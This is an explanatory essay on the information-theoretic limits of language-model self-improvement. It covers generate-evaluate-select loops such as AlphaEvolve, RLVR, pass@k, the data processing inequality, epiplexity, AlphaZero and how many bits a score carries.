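# Can a language model improve beyond what it already contains? Information flow through generate, evaluate and select loops

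## What is a generate, evaluate and select loop, and what does a model "contain"?

A generate, evaluate and select loop is a procedure for getting better outputs from a language model than its first attempt. The model proposes candidates, which may be programs, proofs or answers to a question, and a separate step rates them. The loop keeps the best and either shows them to the model or trains the model on them before it proposes the next batch. Some well-known examples search for algorithms. Google DeepMind (2025) presented AlphaEvolve, which works on entire codebases, as a step beyond FunSearch, its 2023 system for finding single functions.

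The language model in such a loop is the generator. The scorer rates the candidates and can be a proof checker, a test suite, a laboratory measurement, a person or another model. The target is the unknown thing being searched for, such as a correct answer or a better program.

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, called its weights. If a loop around the model produces a program that nobody had written before, then either the model already contained the program in some sense, or the loop added information that the model lacked. People who disagree about this often mean different things by "contain".

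### One round of the loop

Circle packing is a common test problem. The task is to place 26 circles inside a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Before the loop starts, people write a description of the task, a scorer, and a first program that produces a valid packing. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next in AlphaEvolve and in OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on it.

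The loop keeps an archive, a store of programs with their scores. It draws one program from the archive as the parent and builds a prompt from the task description, the parent's code, often a few other earlier programs, the programs' scores, and an instruction to improve the parent. The generator replies with reasoning and a set of edits, and a parser applies the edits to produce a child program. The scorer runs the child, checks that no circles overlap, and returns the sum of the radii. AlphaEvolve's scorer is ordinary deterministic code, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The child then enters the archive with its score, and if the archive is full, the loop deletes a program to make room. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the round repeats hundreds to thousands of times from a single seed program.

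Selection means keeping some candidates and dropping others according to their scores. It happens twice in each round, when the loop picks parents and when it trims the archive. The loop in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) uses very simple rules. Only the top 20 per cent of the pool can become parents, and the loop draws among them in proportion to score. In a pool of 50 programs, ten are eligible, and one that scores 2 is picked twice as often as one that scores 1. Output that does not run scores zero. When the pool overflows, only the highest-scoring programs stay. AlphaEvolve is less strict, and its archive also keeps programs that add variety.

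The content of the prompt matters as much as the choice of parent. *EvoX* (2026) divides the prompt into the parent, an instruction on how to vary it, and an optional "inspiration set" of other candidates. With an inspiration set, the generator can combine ideas from several earlier programs, which is called recombination. Wang and colleagues made recombination optional in their system, and when it is off, the generator receives only the parent. The loop in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) may also add notes on recent improvements or feedback from failed evaluations to the prompt, so evaluation can give the generator much more information than a single score.

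### Archive and weights

The results of all this work can accumulate in two quite different places.

AlphaEvolve never changes its model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts it with TTT-Discover, which adapts the weights to the problem it is solving. AlphaEvolve stores what the search finds in an archive, and those findings reach the generator only through the prompt. Deleting the archive would therefore leave the generator with nothing from the search.

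The alternative is to put the results into the model's weights. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model proposes answers, a test accepts or rejects each one, and training raises the probability of the accepted ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), training uses the score directly in the update. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and one passes, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. With the average, 0.25, as the baseline, the successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 in the update and each failure gets −0.25, so training makes the success more likely and the failures less likely. In both methods, the correct answers come from the model's own proposals, and nobody shows them to the model beforehand.

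One system can use feedback both to improve a single output and to change the model itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the patch. At this stage, the feedback improves the patch but doesn't change the model. If the developers later fine-tune the model on the successful and failed attempts, the same feedback also changes how the model behaves on later tasks. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, between "inference refinement" and "model optimization".

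A fairly direct way to test whether a gain has reached the weights is to take the trained model out of the loop and run it again on the same problem with training switched off. Wang and colleagues did this after adding reinforcement learning to their archive loop. The trained model improved its programs faster than the original model did and reached better scores, and some of the advantage carried over to problems it had not trained on. An AlphaEvolve model would show no gain on this test, however good its archive had become.

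### Three meanings of "the model contains it"

In the weakest sense, a model "contains" an answer if it could output that answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, all above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, a model that samples from all its tokens therefore gives every finite text some probability.

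That makes the claim nearly empty. Consider a network that has had no training at all and spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens. It gives any particular 1,000-token proof a probability of one in 10^5000. This is more than zero, so the untrained network "contains" the proof. It also contains, with the same probability, the proof with a wrong sign in line three, and every other string of that length. A property that holds for all texts alike, true or false, cannot be what anyone means by knowing something. (Many real systems cut off the least likely tokens before they sample, which makes some texts impossible after all. But that is a setting of the sampler and says little about what the model has learned.)

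A more useful claim is that the answer is reachable: it turns up within a number of samples that someone could actually draw. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) includes an example curve for p = 0.04. At that value, one try succeeds 4 per cent of the time, 17 tries have an even chance of at least one success, and 100 tries have a 98 per cent chance. Researchers average the chance of at least one success across a set of problems.

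In practice p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low a result. The paper instead draws n samples, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that k of the n, picked without replacement, include at least one correct sample. Suppose one of ten samples is correct and we want pass@5. The naive formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. Five samples picked from the ten will include the correct one half the time, so the unbiased estimate is 50 per cent.

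Wu and colleagues report that a small reasoning model solved 12 per cent of the questions in a hard graph-colouring task in one attempt, and all of them within 2,048 attempts. A version of the model trained by RLVR solved 96 per cent in one attempt. Training seems to have added a skill if only single attempts are counted, but the base model, meaning the model before RLVR, could already solve every question given enough attempts.

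Reachability has no sharp boundary, though. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 independent samples contain no correct answer, one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a correct answer per sample is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. More samples might still include one. So "the model could not do this" always means that it did not do it in a certain number of tries, under certain sampling settings.

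Sampling can also miss things a model has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions and drew 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates whether a given answer is correct. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer was "Volvo Buses", but BMW has an engine with the same code. The model put 76 per cent of its probability on "BMW" and almost none on "Volvo Buses", while the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

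The researchers had to add the right answer to the list by hand before the probe could pick it, so the result concerns recognising an answer, not finding one. The later paper *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about claims of this type. It describes a model of 0.6 billion parameters that scored exactly 50 per cent because it answered "yes" whenever it was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The cause was a single badly placed threshold between yes and no, though it had looked as if the model worked out the right answers internally without outputting them. Gekhman and colleagues' result seems less exposed to this problem, because they compared rankings of answers to the same question, and a misplaced threshold does not alter a ranking. Even if the result holds, a scorer in a loop cannot select a candidate that the generator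 never proposes.

The most generous claim is that an answer is derivable, meaning that it can be worked out from what the model already has, given enough computation. Anyone who can multiply has everything needed to find the factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97, but most people would still have to work them out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives larger examples. Mathematicians derive new theorems from axioms without collecting any data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. It had only the rules and a learning procedure, both of which are short to write down.

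AlphaZero's skill is logically "contained" in the rules, in the same sense that the rules of chess contain perfect play, which nobody has, and the axioms of arithmetic contain every theorem that anyone will ever prove from them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes the "computational access to consequences already implicit in fixed data" that a system may gain from new information about some mechanism in the outside world. Derivability, like reachability, is informative only once someone states a budget, which here is computing time.

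Some information is neither reachable in any useful sense nor derivable, such as the result of an experiment that no theory predicts. A model can guess the result, but it can't work out by reasoning whether the guess is right, so the result has to come from outside the model.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

We measure a loop's gain in bits. A bit is the information gained when one of two equally likely possibilities is ruled out, such as when we learn how a fair coin landed. Learning which of eight equally likely boxes holds a prize gives three bits, since halving eight boxes three times leaves one. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so rarer outcomes carry more information.

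Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes, and it measures how uncertain we are before we see the result. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because we can usually predict the result.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin flip and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report, our uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. Afterwards, the reported side has a 90% chance of being correct, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between the report and the coin is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the friend reports at random, the mutual information is zero.

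For a loop, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the target and the state of the model, or of the model and archive together. Li and colleagues base their analysis on the model's state alone. Mutual information requires a target that could have turned out differently, and it ignores how long a computation takes. For example, once the number 8,051 is known, there is no uncertainty left about its factors by this measure, however long they take to find.

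### A hidden string of twenty digits

These quantities are easy to count in a toy case. Someone flips a fair coin 20 times, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and hides the result. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely strings, so the entropy of the target is 20 bits. The generator proposes 20-digit strings and starts with no information about the target, so it picks each digit at random. The scorer has the hidden string and comes in two versions. One returns only whether the whole guess is right, yes or no. The other returns the number of positions that match, from 0 to 20. For example, if the hidden string were 1011 and the guess 1001, the first scorer would return "no" and the second would return 3.

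The hidden string is a possible output from the first guess, with a probability of about one in a million. Yet the mutual information between generator and string is zero, so a string can be a possible output even when the generator has no information about it. The string is also not reachable on an ordinary budget, since 8,192 independent guesses find it less than 1 per cent of the time and an even chance of finding it takes about 727,000. It is not derivable either, because it was set by coin flips, whose results can't be deduced from anything else. Real generators always have some information about their task, and for them the three meanings are much harder to separate.

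In the toy case, the question about improvement splits into three questions with separate answers: whether the system ends up with any of the 20 bits, whether those bits entered through the scores, the recombination of earlier guesses, or both, and whether they stay in the model. On the second question, the term "closed" can confuse readers because the literature uses it in two ways. Yang and colleagues call their self-improvement system "closed-loop" because it runs without people, and they allow it outside verifiers. Li and colleagues call a loop closed only if nothing but the model's own state and random numbers shapes the next round, and open if an outside signal about the target also shapes it. Only the second meaning bears on where information can come from. The third question is separate because a list of past guesses and their scores may be enough to determine the whole string while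 the generator's weights hold none of it.

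## Does information theory rule out improvement?

Processing data cannot increase the mutual information between the data and their source, a theorem known as the data processing inequality. People often argue from this theorem that a model trained only on its own output can't improve, because it can't end up with more information than it had at the start. The theorem's implications for a language model depend on whether an outside signal enters the loop and whether mutual information is the right measure of what the model gains.

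### The data processing inequality

In the earlier example, a friend watches a fair coin and misreports the result one time in ten, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. Suppose a second friend, who did not see the coin, passes the report on and also makes a mistake one time in ten. The relayed report is right if neither friend errs or if both do, which happens 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and it carries only 0.32 bits. A more careful second friend would lose less information, but no second friend, however clever, could add any about the coin, because he has only the first report to work from.

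For the general case, let X be the target, D the data, and Z whatever a procedure makes out of the data, such as a trained model. I(X; D) stands for the mutual information between X and D. The conditional mutual information I(X; Z | D) is the number of bits that Z adds about X, on average, for someone who already has D. By the chain rule of information theory, the information that D and Z together give about X equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. We can count in either order, so

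I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

Suppose the procedure had no access to X except through D. Then Z adds nothing for someone who has D, and I(X; Z | D) is zero. That leaves

I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z).

Mutual information is never negative, so I(X; Z) is at most I(X; D), which is the inequality. The subtracted term is the information lost in processing, which is 0.21 bits in the example with two friends.

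Li and colleagues, who give this proof, also show that the randomness in training doesn't raise the bound. This randomness, R, includes the starting weights, the order of the examples and the sampling of text. Even if R is counted as part of the data, it has no connection with X, so D and R together give exactly as much information about X as D alone. In the example of the two friends, the second friend could relay the report a thousand times, with fresh mistakes each time. A listener who took the majority would recover the first friend's report almost perfectly, and would then have 0.53 bits. More repetitions can't help, because they remove only the second friend's errors.

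### Closed loops

In a closed loop, the model generates text, trains on it, and generates again, with no outside signal. Write Z_t for the model's state at round t. Everything that happens after that point depends on the target only through Z_t, so the inequality gives

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

Li and colleagues assume that the next model depends only on the generated text, but real training usually starts from the old weights. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) extends the bound to updates that use both the old weights and the new text. The text is generated from the old weights and noise, so the weights and text together contain no more information about the target than the old weights alone.

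So a generator that starts with zero bits of information about the hidden string of twenty digits still has zero bits after any number of closed rounds. The loop can still change the generator a great deal. If each round trains the generator on its most frequent guess, it will soon propose a single string almost every time. This will look like confidence, but the chance that the string is right will still be about one in a million.

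The inequality allows the information to stay constant, but Li and colleagues expect it to fall in practice because each round uses a finite sample and training is imperfect. They think this explains model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own text get worse.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a system that does no training. Several copies of one model debate a question. They receive the evidence once, at the start, and afterwards exchange only their own outputs, so information about the evidence can only decline from round to round. This bound no longer applies if the system supplies the evidence again in each round or the agents can go back and read it, because information about the evidence can then build up.

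### Open loops

Li and colleagues define an outside signal by two conditions. It influences which outputs the loop keeps or reinforces, and the model's own output distribution does not settle what it will be. Call the signal S. The next model now comes from the old model and S together, so the inequality applies to the pair, and the chain rule splits the result:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

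After the round, the model has at most the information about the target that it had before, plus any new information about the target that the signal provides. Without a signal, the closed-loop bound applies, and the model cannot gain information about the target.

When the signal is a verdict on a random guess, S in the formula has to include both the verdict and the guess it refers to. Suppose the target is a single coin flip, the model guesses heads or tails at random, and a scorer answers "right" or "wrong". The guess alone carries no information about the coin, and neither does the verdict alone, because "right" is equally likely whichever way the coin landed. Together they determine how the coin landed, which is one bit of information. If S were only the verdict, the formula would put the ceiling at zero, and the loop would exceed it on the first try. The example makes precise an informal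 point from Li and colleagues, that random sampling supplies candidates, the outside signal distinguishes between them, and neither is enough without the other.

A loop can gain less information than the bound allows. The training step may fail to absorb the scorer's signal. In the extreme case, a model with frozen weights and no archive gains nothing, however informative the scorer is. Training may also overwrite information the model already held, so that the total falls even though new information arrived. The last term in the bound counts only information that is new to the model, so a verdict the model could have predicted with certainty adds nothing, and neither does repeating the same test on the same answer. As a model gets better at a fixed set of problems, the same scorer tends to provide less new information.

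A signal can also come from outside and still be uninformative. A scorer that always picks the longer answer affects what the loop keeps and is outside the generator's control, but its choices may carry no information about which answers are correct. Li and colleagues call a pipeline open only if the signal carries information about the target that the data don't already contain. They acknowledge that their criterion largely formalises an intuitive observation and doesn't predict how many samples a given pipeline will need.

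### The problem of known rules

According to the theory so far, closed loops can't gain information, and open loops can gain as much as the outside signal provides. This answer is less clear-cut when the scorer only applies rules that the system already has.

Under mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory, perfect play in Go counts as known once the rules are known, just as the factors of 8,051 count as known once the number is known. A program that applies the rules and announces the winner therefore gives zero bits to someone who knows the rules. A proof checker likewise gives zero bits to someone who knows the axioms, because the axioms and the text of the proof already determine the verdict. The term for the outside signal in the open-loop bound is then zero, so a system that starts with the rules seems unable to learn anything by playing.

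AlphaZero learned a great deal this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The network starts with random weights. To choose a move, the program searches through possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that the program has seldom tried. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules then assign −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

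Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 more to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a former computer world champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72. It won 90 of 100 games of shogi, or Japanese chess, against the champion program Elmo. During training, it found by itself the twelve chess openings that humans play most.

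Finzi and colleagues ask where the trained network's knowledge of chess came from. The rules of chess fit into a few thousand bits, while the network has tens of millions of parameters. Its random starting weights contained no information about chess, so one can say that the rules were new information. But they added at most those few thousand bits, and the rules alone are only what a beginner knows after the first lesson.

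AlphaZero's progress does not contradict the inequality. By Shannon's measure, it never had any uncertainty to reduce, so a bound on the reduction of uncertainty does not limit its progress. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* makes the more general point that two learners can satisfy the same bound and still differ greatly in what they find with finite resources, so the inequality is a starting point and not a "method-selection theorem".

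However, the case exposes a weakness in the account of open and closed loops. Li and colleagues count proof checkers among the outside signals that bring in information, but in Shannon's sense a proof checker adds no information to a model that already holds the axioms. It seems informative only because the model has not worked out which proofs are valid, and mutual information doesn't capture that kind of uncertainty. This gap also undermines the inference that performance cannot rise if information cannot. AlphaZero is a closed loop if we count the rules as part of the system, yet it became one of the strongest players in the world.

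### Information for a limited observer

A way out is to measure information relative to an observer with limited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, took this step with a quantity they call V-information, where V is the set of predictors that the observer can use. To find out how much a message M tells such an observer about an outcome Y, we first let the observer predict Y without the message, using the best predictor in V, and then let it predict again with the message. Each time, we take the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. The V-information is the difference between the two averages:

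I_V(M → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | M).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the results can be quite different. Suppose an intercepted message says whether a fleet will sail tomorrow, and both answers are equally likely. The enemy has encrypted it, and our observer is a program that can read English but can't break ciphers. Its best prediction from the encrypted text is still fifty-fifty, so the V-information is zero. Once someone decrypts the message, the program can read off the answer, and the V-information is one bit. The mutual information is one bit in both cases, because a reader with unlimited computing time could have broken the cipher. Decryption is pure processing, yet it has created information that this observer can use. (Xu and colleagues make the argument with RSA, a widely used cipher whose encryption key is public.)

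Finzi and colleagues raise two objections to V-information. It limits the computation used to run a predictor but doesn't count the computation needed to find a good one. More importantly, it measures how unpredictable something remains, not how much an observer had to learn to predict it. They propose a pair of quantities to address both objections.

Imagine sending a dataset W to someone in two parts. The first part is a program P that models the data, and the second is the data themselves, in a code based on P's predictions. A better program makes the second part shorter, but its own length counts too. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the one for which the total,

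|P| + average of log₂(1/P(W)),

is smallest, where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, and it measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The average length of the second part is the time-bounded entropy, and it measures what still looks random to that observer.

A long series of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts the digits better than a very short one that treats each digit as a coin flip. A series that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin flips. Suppose it turns a seed of 256 bits into a million digits. The Shannon entropy of the output is 256 bits, since the seed determines every digit. But Finzi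 and colleagues prove that for an observer with a realistic time limit, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output, while the epiplexity stays close to constant. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has shown. If they do, a deterministic computation can produce almost a million bits of apparent information with almost no structure to learn.

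### An experiment with cellular automata

Other computations produce structure, as Finzi and colleagues found with elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change in steps. A rule sets each cell's next value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Those three values can combine in eight ways, so eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. The researchers ran a rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the last row from the first.

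Someone who can run the rule has no uncertainty about the last row, whichever rule it is. The networks had to predict the row directly, and their success depended on the rule. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, they soon predicted the last row almost perfectly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30, their predictions never became better than coin flips. With rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and the data had high epiplexity and some randomness. All three datasets took the same number of steps to compute and came from programs of almost the same length.

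A second experiment, which gave cleaner numbers, used rows of 32 cells and only four steps of rule 30. The researchers hid the first h cells of the starting row from the network, with h between 0 and 5. Each hidden cell was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the network had no way of knowing which, so with five cells hidden, 32 starting rows were possible. The network's average prediction error for the whole final row settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum, and neither larger models nor more training data lowered it. The computing needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h.

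The measured epiplexity also grew with h. To reach the minimum, the network had to do something that the program behind the data, which applies the rule and hides cells, never does. As the network predicts the final row cell by cell, each cell it sees rules out some of the possible starting rows. The results fit a strategy of running all the candidates forward and dropping those that don't match. Training therefore gave the network a skill that was not in the program, but no advance knowledge of the hidden cells.

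The amount of structure to be learned also depends on the computing budget. In a third experiment, with 64 steps of rule 54, networks that predicted the last row directly learned more structure as their budget grew. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out intermediate rows became the better choice, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think that these networks had found the simple solution, which is to apply the rule step by step. This solution requires learning only the rule, but an observer without enough compute to run every step has to learn shortcuts, which contain more structure than the rule.

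They explain AlphaZero the same way. A short program that searches every line of play to the end would play chess perfectly without any knowledge of openings or strategy, but no computer could ever finish running it. A player with a realistic amount of computation needs judgement about positions, and self-play put such judgement into AlphaZero's weights. The match against Stockfish is consistent with this explanation. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. The smaller search was enough because the network identified the moves worth examining.

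This explanation has less formal support than the examples suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with growing epiplexity exist, again under a cryptographic assumption, but their proof guarantees only that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's length, which they concede is very modest. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes from estimates based on training runs, and they explain AlphaZero by analogy with those runs.

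Epiplexity also measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is useful. The researchers trained models on online chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the models that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, but about equally good at chess puzzles.

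### Facts, consequences and randomness

These results separate three things that can enter a loop. One is outside facts, such as the hidden cells in the second experiment. No amount of computing recovers them, and the data processing inequality applies to them in full. A model can gain such facts only from a signal that carries them, and only up to the open-loop bound.

The skill of eliminating candidates is a computed consequence, and so is AlphaZero's judgement of positions. A loop can add such consequences to a model without any outside facts, by doing more computation than the model can do in a single answer and storing the result. Information theory therefore doesn't rule out this kind of improvement, even in a closed loop, though it doesn't guarantee it. There is no known equivalent of the open-loop bound for computed consequences. Finzi and colleagues think the length of a program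 probably sets no fixed limit on the structure in its output. In practice, the limits are computing time and what the premises imply.

One can tell the two apart by asking whether a reader with unlimited computing time, but no access to the scorer, could have predicted the score. In circle packing the reader could, because the sum of the radii can be calculated from the candidate program. Those scores therefore bring in no outside facts for a model that already has the task description, however useful they are to the search. The reader could not predict a program's speed on a particular chip without a complete description of the chip, and usually could not predict a laboratory measurement or a person's preference. A test suite combines both kinds of information, because running the tests is computation, but the expected results record what somebody wanted the program to do, and a model that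 has not seen them can't derive them.

Randomness adds neither facts nor consequences. A model that trains on random strings can at best memorise them, and nothing it memorises helps with the next string. Randomness does add variety to the candidates, but pseudorandom numbers are enough for that. Finzi and colleagues point out that language models usually sample with pseudorandom numbers, so the process is deterministic once the seed is set. A closed loop that samples this way is one long computation from the starting weights and the seed.

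## How much information does a score carry?

In one round, an open loop can gain no more information about its target than the outside signal provides. A yes-or-no score provides at most one bit per candidate, and often far less, depending on the share of candidates that pass.

### The limit for a yes-or-no score

Suppose a candidate passes with probability p. A pass carries log₂(1/p) bits and a fail carries log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits, so the average is the entropy of the verdict:

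H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The verdict can give at most H(p) bits of information about the target. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the verdict removes exactly as much uncertainty about the target as knowing the target would remove about the verdict, and the verdict has only H(p) bits of uncertainty to remove.

When half the candidates pass, each pass/fail verdict carries up to 1 bit. When one in a thousand passes, a verdict carries at most 0.011 bits on average, and most of that comes from the rare pass, which carries about 10 bits. A fail carries about 0.0014 bits because it was almost certain. The formula is symmetric, so a test that 999 in a thousand candidates pass has the same maximum average.

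A similar limit applies when the scorer only computes, as a proof checker does. If we fix the random seed, the loop's end state depends only on the verdicts it receives. There are at most 2^n possible sequences of n yes-or-no verdicts, so the loop can reach at most 2^n end states after n verdicts.

A score with K possible values can carry up to log₂ K bits. But many loops discard most of this information by keeping only the highest-scoring candidate in each batch. Choosing one of N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, because the choice has only N possible results. For N = 1,000, this is just under 10 bits for the whole batch, or about 0.01 bits per candidate.

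### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest loop of this kind is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. The usual measure of its effect is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new output distribution and the generator's own. To compute it, we take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and average over answers drawn from the new distribution.

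To calculate it, give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, where u is the share of the generator's answers that score lower. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N has a rank below u only if all N answers do, which happens with probability u^N. Its rank therefore has density N u^(N−1), where the density for a single answer was 1. The divergence is the average of ln(N u^(N−1)), or

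ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u).

For the best of N, the average of ln u is −1/N, so the result is

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For N = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. Doubling N adds about one bit, so the next bit requires another thousand samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula, which several papers had used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. The derivation treats ranks as continuous, which assumes that no single answer has a noticeable probability. Suppose there are two equally likely answers and one is better. With ten samples, the better answer almost always appears, and the distribution moves by 0.99 bits. It can never move by more than 1 bit, but the formula gives 2.0 bits for ten samples and keeps growing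 as samples are added. The formula is nearly exact when the samples are very unlikely to include duplicates, as with long texts. On short questions, such as the capital of France, Beirami and colleagues found the bound loose at about 20 samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of distance between distributions.

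Selection can move the output by at most 8.5 bits, whatever the scorer rewards. The scorer determines how much of that movement is towards the target.

### Dividing the bits of the hidden string

If the generator guesses the hidden string of 20 binary digits at random, a yes-or-no scorer passes about one guess in 1,048,576, so each score carries about 0.00002 bits on average. Finding the string takes about a million tries on average, or half that if the generator never repeats a guess.

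With the scorer that counts matching digits, 21 tries are enough. The loop guesses any string, then flips the digits one at a time and keeps each flip that raises the count. After the first guess and twenty flips, every digit is right. This method is inefficient because each flip gives only one bit (the count goes up or down). For a random guess, the count is usually close to 10 but varies enough to carry 3.2 bits. A player who got 3.2 bits from every try would need only seven tries.

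The yes-or-no scorer can also be paired with a better generator that gets each digit right with probability 0.8, independently on every try. This generator produces the whole string with probability 0.8^20, or about once in 87 tries. Beirami and colleagues show that sampling until a candidate passes moves the output distribution by exactly the logarithm of 1 over the pass rate, which here is 6.4 bits. A uniform guesser would have needed 20 bits, so the better generator supplies the other 13.6.

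The better generator also makes each of the scorer's verdicts more informative. At a pass rate of one in 87, a verdict carries 0.09 bits, more than 4,000 times as much as with uniform guesses.

This division into 13.6 and 6.4 bits measures the probability placed on the right answer, not mutual information. If the generator's errors are independent from one try to the next, anyone can recover the string without a scorer by drawing a few hundred samples and taking the more common digit in each position. Such a generator already has all 20 bits in Shannon's sense, and selection only makes it output them. Another generator might make a fixed guess for each digit, with an 80 per cent chance of being right. It would have only 5.6 bits of mutual information with the string, and selection could not improve its answer because every try would contain the same mistakes. Both generators get about 80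 per cent of the digits right, so sampling each of them once in a benchmark would not reveal the difference.

### One bit per episode

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt at a problem, and in RLVR each attempt is usually just marked right or wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that the model therefore learns only about one bit per episode, however long the answer is. In supervised training, the model learns to predict a given text, so every token provides information. If an episode has thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousand times less information per token.

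The gap looks even wider in *bits per sample*, which points out that each verdict carries at most one bit. A model that rarely succeeds gets far less than that, and the essay argues that models rarely succeed for most of training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls it puzzling, for this reason, that reinforcement learning works.

For a comparison with pretraining, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* divides its estimate of the size of GPT-4's weights by its estimate of the number of training tokens. The result is about 3 bits of capacity per token, counting about 30 bits for every weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that full training stored about 4 bits per weight in small networks, which would reduce the figure to 0.4 bits per token. Even at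 that rate, an episode of 10,000 tokens would offer thousands of bits in pretraining and at most one bit in RLVR.

If reinforcement learning absorbs so little information, a small change to the weights should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter, whose size depends on a number called the rank. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter, with rank 1, had 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training all the weights.

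This result agrees with the one-bit argument but hardly tests it, because the adapter had far more capacity than the argument requires. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 79 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems with a rank-1 adapter, and that no higher rank did better. At ranks of 128 and above, the score fell below 5 per cent. The paper attributes this drop to unstable training, so it is weak evidence of how many bits the task needs.

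In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers in a model with about 7 billion parameters, using 7,500 school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers raised it to 83 per cent.

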